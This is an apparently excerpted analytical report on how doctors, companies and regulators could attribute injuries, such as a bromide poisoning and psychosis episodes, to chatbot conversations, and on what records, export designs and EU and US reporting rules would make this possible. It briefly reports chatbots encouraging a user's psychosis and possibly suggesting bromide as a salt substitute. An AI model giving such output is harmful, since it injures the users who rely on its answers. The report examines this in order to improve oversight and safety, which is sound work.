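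The 31% is probably too low in one respect, since it leaves out people whose first episode came sooner or was more severe because of a chatbot, but who would have had one later in the same three months anyway. They count as expected cases, even though the injury would not have happened in that form without the conversation.

The San Francisco woman's lost sleep would then lower the starting estimate, and the chatbot's recorded encouragement would raise it. A general result would make an expert's testimony more credible, because it would settle whether a conversation can contribute to psychosis. But the result would not show what the chatbot wrote to her, or that she was one of the extra cases.

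A ratio close to 1 would make each claim harder to believe, but it would not settle every case in the company's favour. An average over all users and models could hide real harm to a small group, such as people in early psychosis who used one version of GPT-4o.

Bromism is a very different problem because hardly anyone gets it. If one person in ten million were poisoned by bromide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. If one user in 1,000 had recently asked what could replace chloride, and asking was unconnected to being poisoned, both would happen to the same person about once every 11 years. Both rates are guesses. If both were ten times too low, there would be about nine such coincidences a year, and chance could easily explain a single case. Even then, psychosis would produce far more coincidences. If one user in 100 had recently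 asked ChatGPT a particular question, about 2,250 of the 225,000 expected first episodes would be among those users.

Because bromism is rare, a single report of it deserves more attention than a single report of psychosis, and can be taken seriously without a population study. But its rarity makes only coincidence less likely, not other explanations. The man's plan to give up chloride could have led him both to ask ChatGPT and to buy sodium bromide, whatever it answered.

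## Records and disclosures that would make attribution easier

Attributing the bromism case to ChatGPT would require evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* doesn't explain why the doctors had no access to the conversation log. The man may have deleted the chat, refused to share it or used ChatGPT without an account, or his doctors may never have asked to see it. Each problem has a different solution, and some solutions are much easier to implement than others.

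### What a useful record contains

The fourth link, that the injury is real, requires medical evidence, so no chat record can establish it. The records in the table help with the other four.

| Record | What it can show | Links it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Text of both sides | What the user asked, what the chatbot wrote, and any plan the user already had | First, second and fifth |
| Time of each message | Whether the answer came before a purchase, a missed dose or a first symptom | First, third and fifth |
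| Model version | Which system to test afterwards | Second |
| Hidden instructions | How the company had told the model to behave | Second |
| Stored memories and custom instructions | What the chatbot already knew about the user | Second and fifth |
| Regenerated, edited or deleted replies | Which answers the user rejected before settling on one | Second and fifth |
| Warnings shown outside the reply | Banners or crisis-line panels that a copy of the text may omit | Second and third |

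If the text of the conversation survives, it shows what the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot's version and hidden instructions mainly help explain why. The version and instructions matter much more when the text is lost, because an investigator who repeats the question has to recreate the original conditions.

A company could make attribution easier, without storing more data about its users, by publishing a dated list of the model versions behind each product and the instructions given to each version. Anthropic has published dated copies of the main instructions for its Claude apps since 2024. With a full list, a doctor who knew only that a patient had used the free version of ChatGPT in early March could look up the model versions and instructions in use at the time. The list would have to include experiments, since companies sometimes give different users different versions on the same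 day.

### What companies keep and users can export

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in an account until the user deletes them, unless an employer or school that runs the account has set its own limit. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it.

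OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it must do so for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity. Chats in the second group don't help an investigator, because nobody can tell whose they were. Deleting a chat also doesn't delete files the user saved separately, such as a photograph of a chemical's label.

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says these chats create no new memories but can still draw on existing memories and custom instructions if the user leaves personalisation on. A temporary chat can therefore reflect months of earlier conversations without leaving a record in the account.

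Other companies keep chats for different lengths of time. In 2025 Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period, and Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them. These policies change, so an investigator needs the one that applied when the conversation took place.

ChatGPT users can download their chat history, which includes message times. But the download doesn't always identify the model, and anyone can edit the files before passing them on.

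### A signed export for the clinician

A digital signature would solve the editing problem, and a careful design would let patients share a few messages without handing over everything:

1. The company adds a random number to each message, along with the time and the model version, and calculates a hash of the result. The random number stops anyone from working out a short message, such as "yes", by trying likely words.
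2. The company puts the hashes in order and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the company can produce it.
3. The patient chooses which messages to share, and gives the clinician those messages, their random numbers and the signed list.
4. The clinician's software recalculates the hashes and checks that they match the list.

If a conversation had 60 messages and the patient shared four, the clinician could confirm that the four were genuine, see where they came in the conversation, and know to ask about the other 56, one of which might contain a warning. The export could also give the number and dates of the patient's other conversations, so the clinician could tell if whole conversations were missing.

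The signature would show that the messages match the company's records, but not who was typing, whether the patient read the whole answer, or whether the company had recorded everything correctly. It would be most useful in a dispute. A doctor who trusts a patient can learn nearly as much from the patient's phone.

### Preserving chats after an injury

A signed export works only if the chat still exists. A company could be required to keep the chat once somebody reports an injury. The EU's AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 73, a company investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider.

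If a chatbot may have contributed to an injury, the patient, or a clinician with the patient's consent, could report the relevant dates to the company. The company would copy the messages from those dates into a sealed store, along with the model version, instructions and memories. No employee would read the copy without the patient's permission or a court order, and the company would delete it after perhaps a year unless somebody had started a claim.

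Patients with psychosis may be too ill to decide whether to preserve their chats. A clinician could then request a short hold on deletion without seeing any messages, and the patient could confirm or cancel it after recovery. Relatives who request a hold should have to give some proof of the injury, because an abusive partner could otherwise use a false report to stop someone from deleting their chats.

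A hold on deleting chats would work best for injuries that appear quickly, such as an overdose or a missed stroke. Bromism develops too slowly for a hold to work well. The man ate bromide for three months before he went to hospital. If he had deleted the chat on the day he read it, a 30-day deletion period would have ended about two months before any doctor could have reported the injury.

### Access after a death

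Bereaved families may have no right to see a chat even if it exists. Adult users could name somebody to receive their conversations after death, or state that nobody should. If the person who died had made no choice, a coroner or judge could read the messages first and release those that bear on the death.

Britain has a partial precedent. A law passed in 2025 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require online services to preserve a dead child's data when a coroner is investigating. The law applies to services covered by the country's online safety rules, and whether a chatbot is covered can depend on its features.

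Parents have a strong claim to know what a chatbot wrote to their child shortly before a suicide. But the child may also have talked about the parents, a friend's abuse or a secret relationship in the same conversation. Some of this can stay private if a coroner reads the messages first, although the coroner may have to disclose a family conflict because it is another possible cause of the death.

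### Access to retired models

Keeping retired models would help when the text of a conversation has been permanently lost. Storing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is cheap compared with running the model for the public. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise to let outsiders use them.

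For an injury investigation, the company would also have to keep the old instructions and filters, since the same model can behave very differently in an app and through an API. It could run each retired model for a week every few months and accept questions from approved researchers. The researchers should choose the questions and receive every answer, so that nobody has to rely on tests the company selected for its own product. Restricting access would also keep models with outdated safeguards away from the public.

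Researchers with a working copy of ChatGPT 3.5 could ask it about replacing chloride in two series of 300 trials, one with the word "eat" in the question and one without. If bromide never came up in one series, they could rule out a rate above about 1% for that wording. If it came up as a food in a third of the answers, the man's account would become much easier to believe.

### A standard adverse-event form

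Doctors also need somewhere to record what they know while they can still find out more. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes the term "digital psychopathovigilance" for systematically identifying and studying such events. Its definition covers cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational and psychiatric outcomes. The bromism case would qualify because the man became psychotic, but a poisoning that caused only kidney failure would not.

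The draft below covers physical injuries too. The last column shows what his doctors could have entered from the published facts.

| Field | What to enter | The bromism case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporter | Role, and whether the reporter has read the conversation | Treating doctors, who had not |
| 2. Patient | Age band, sex and a code instead of a name | Man, about 60 |
| 3. Injury | Diagnosis, first symptom, hospital care and outcome | Bromism with psychosis; first symptom undated; three weeks in hospital; recovered |
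| 4. Proof of injury | Test results or examination | Blood bromide of 1700 mg/L |
| 5. Product | Name, version, account type, and how the reporter knows | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, inferred from the timeline |
| 6. Conversation dates | First and last relevant message, and how the reporter knows | Not reported |
| 7. Transcript | Full, partial or "no transcript available", with the reason | No transcript available; reason not given |
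| 8. Words at issue | Exact question and answer, or a recall account marked as such and dated | Patient's recall, paraphrased by his doctors |
| 9. Warnings | Any in the reply or elsewhere on the screen | Unknown |
| 10. Action taken | What the person did, when, and the evidence for it | Ate sodium bromide for three months, by his own account; no receipt mentioned |
| 11. Other influences on the answer | Memories, custom instructions and earlier chats | Unknown |
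| 12. Other causes | Illness, drugs, lost sleep, other sources and existing plans | Already planned to give up chloride; very restrictive diet |
| 13. Follow-up | Consent to contact the company, and any request to preserve the chat | Not reported |

The transcript field should offer a fixed list of reasons for a missing transcript: nobody asked, the patient refused, the patient deleted it, it was a temporary chat or there was no account, the device is locked, or the company refused. If the reason on most forms was "nobody asked", hospitals could fix the problem by training their staff, but training would achieve little if most transcripts had been deleted. Recording the reason would also help researchers judge whether cases with transcripts resemble those without.

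The form deliberately has no box for whether the chatbot caused the injury. The doctor filling it in will often have only the patient's account, and an assessor can judge the cause later with more evidence. Poison centres would be a sensible place to start collecting the forms for poisonings, since doctors already call them about patients like this one.

### What companies have to report in December 2026

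Among reporting laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering a case like this. Article 55 sets a reporting rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 sets another for AI systems in uses the Act classes as high-risk.

The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026. The article covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold and GPT-3.5 below it. The missing version number could therefore determine whether Article 55 applied to an injury like the man's.

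The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code signed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, requires companies to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10. A company must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model played a causal role. Signatories also agree to check media reports, research papers and incident databases, so they are unlikely to miss a widely covered case.

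The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model. The final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, adds the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Commission published a template with matching fields in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

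If the same poisoning happened in Lyon today and involved a current ChatGPT model, three weeks in hospital would count as serious harm under the Commission's draft guidance. The guidance treats an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident, which is almost the same as the fifth link. It also accepts indirect causes, such as a faulty image analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment.

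But the draft excludes harm that results from users' own mistakes or from unexpected misuse. OpenAI could argue that nobody expects a user to eat a cleaning chemical. The patient could answer that people ask chatbots about diet all the time. The guidance also covers Article 73, not Article 55, although both use the term "serious incident". The company would probably still have to report the Lyon case if it found the patient's account believable.

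OpenAI might have very little to put in the report. Published case reports are anonymous, so it couldn't look up the conversation without learning who the patient was. It would have to contact the doctors, who would need the patient's permission to identify him. The last field of the form is for that permission, so that the doctors can get it while it is still easy to do so.

Other doctors might never learn of the report either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU system has a mandate to combine these reports or make them public.

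Article 73 would not cover the Lyon case, because a general chatbot answering a question about salt isn't a high-risk system under the Act. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Article 73 also has little practical effect yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

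The same regulation puts the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include ChatGPT. The office can order such a company to keep data that the office needs to check compliance with the Act. Such an order could preserve a transcript, but the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a family couldn't count on getting a copy.

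American law requires much less:

| Rule | Who it applies to | Would a company have to report a similar poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Probably, if it happened in the EU and the company suspected its model |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | No |
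| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody is bound by it | No, but it could record the case |
| Medical-device rules | Makers of products with a medical purpose | No, unless the maker intended the chatbot for such a purpose |

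Mengesha and colleagues describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act as covering only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Hundreds of poisonings arising from separate conversations would probably not qualify.

SB 243, which California passed in 2025, deals with companion chatbots and suicide. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. These reports could show whether a safeguard is in use, but not who was injured or what the chatbot wrote. The law also lets injured users sue, which might make a transcript available in an individual case.

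The OECD framework is a voluntary list of 29 items for describing an AI incident. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so the bromism case would qualify. A government could base a compulsory system on the framework, but the framework alone gives nobody an incentive to find the transcript.

### Why medical-device rules mostly don't apply

Medical-device reporting rules would suit chatbot injuries better than most AI laws do. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The EU's definition of a device incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side effects, as well as malfunctions.

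But a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Companies offer general chatbots for many uses, from recipes to computer code, and usually tell users not to rely on them for medical decisions. Such a disclaimer isn't always enough, since regulators can also consider how the company advertises the product, but it keeps most general chatbots outside the rules.

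Mengesha and colleagues note that healthcare organisations have been relatively slow to adopt AI, which has left consumers using general chatbots as health tools by default. As of May 2026, the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder. A company that seeks approval for a cautious medical chatbot takes on a duty to report injuries. A company that offers a general chatbot usually has no such duty, even though far more people use it to ask the same questions.

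Regulators could partly close this gap by requiring companies whose chatbots have a very large number of users to file a report when a clinician submits evidence of a serious injury. This would be far less demanding than regulating every chatbot as a medical device, and companies wouldn't have to search users' conversations for signs of illness.

### Privacy, lawsuits, liability and cost

Keeping every chat for years would make attribution easier, but it would put the privacy of hundreds of millions of people at risk to investigate a small number of injuries. Preserving chats from selected dates after an injury is reported is much less intrusive, but it can't save a chat that the user deleted months before falling ill. No system can delete a chat immediately and still recover it later. For injuries that develop slowly, it seems better to accept that some cases will remain unresolved.

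Stored conversations can also end up in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the injury. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained models on their chats. Its usual promise to delete chats within 30 days makes an exception for legal requirements.

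According to TechSpot, a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts after government and police requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. These numbers are small for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but people care about the worst that could happen to their own messages as well as what usually happens.

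A law could forbid the use of preserved chats for anything except the reported injury, much as the AI Office's powers are limited to enforcing the AI Act. A company's promise to do the same wouldn't be enough, because a court could override it. Even with a good law, the patient's privacy would conflict with the company's defense in the injury case. The company has a fair reason to look for other causes in the patient's conversations about drugs, sleep or family trouble, which may be the messages the patient most wants to keep private. A judge can restrict the search but can't keep those messages private while letting the company rely on them.

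People might also confide less if they knew that a chat could be preserved. A lawyer for the teenager whose ChatGPT history ended up in court told reporters that a 15-year-old may type things he wouldn't tell a therapist, parent or friend. If he stopped typing them, he might tell a person instead, or nobody. Keeping temporary chats available and requiring consent for holds would reduce this risk. But people would then probably use temporary chats for the most sensitive subjects, including suicide, where a transcript would often be most useful.

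Companies have reasons to keep few records and report little, since a detailed log can help a plaintiff and a report to a regulator can look like a confession. American medical device rules solve the second problem by stating that filing a report is not an admission that the product caused the injury. A log would still be evidence, but it can also help the company. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on the referrals to help in the boy's transcripts, an argument it couldn't make if it had deleted them.

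The cost of storage is a weak reason for refusing to preserve chats. If a chatbot handles 3 billion exchanges a day at 5 kilobytes each, that comes to 15 terabytes a day, or about 5,500 terabytes a year. At $30 per terabyte per month, storing a full year's text would cost around $165,000 a month, and storing only the chats linked to reported injuries would cost almost nothing. Checking identities, handling disputes and running old models would cost more because they take staff and computing time. A small developer might struggle to afford that, so it would make sense to start with the largest companies.

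### The bromism case with better records

If the man's chat was still in his account, a complete export would have settled the first two links, including whether the answer was about food or cleaning. It would also have shown the date, the model version, whether he asked more than once, and any warnings in the replies.

The third link would have needed evidence from outside ChatGPT, such as an order confirmation dated just after the conversation.

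In the earlier illustration, an investigator who was 80% sure of each of the four undocumented links could be only about 41% sure of all four. A transcript containing the dangerous advice would make the first two nearly certain and raise the combined probability to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the order confirmation then raised the third link to 95%, the combined probability would be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. Nearly all the remaining doubt would be about the fifth link, whether the man would have found and eaten bromide without ChatGPT. A transcript could also have reduced the combined probability to almost zero, for instance by showing that ChatGPT had told him bromide was poisonous.

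The transcript might also have contained some evidence on the fifth link. Asking "What could I use instead of chloride?" would suggest he had no substitute in mind, whereas asking "Is sodium bromide a good replacement for salt?" would show he had found the idea elsewhere. But even the first question wouldn't show where he would have looked next if ChatGPT had given him a safe answer.

If he had deleted the chat when he first read it, or used ChatGPT without an account, most of these proposals would have come too late. Researchers could still have tested the old model, and the form would have recorded why there was no transcript. But if the chat was still there, his doctors could have seen it without any new law or technology. He was in hospital for three weeks and recovered enough to explain his diet, so somebody could have asked him to open ChatGPT and search his history for "bromide". The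 case report doesn't record whether anyone did.
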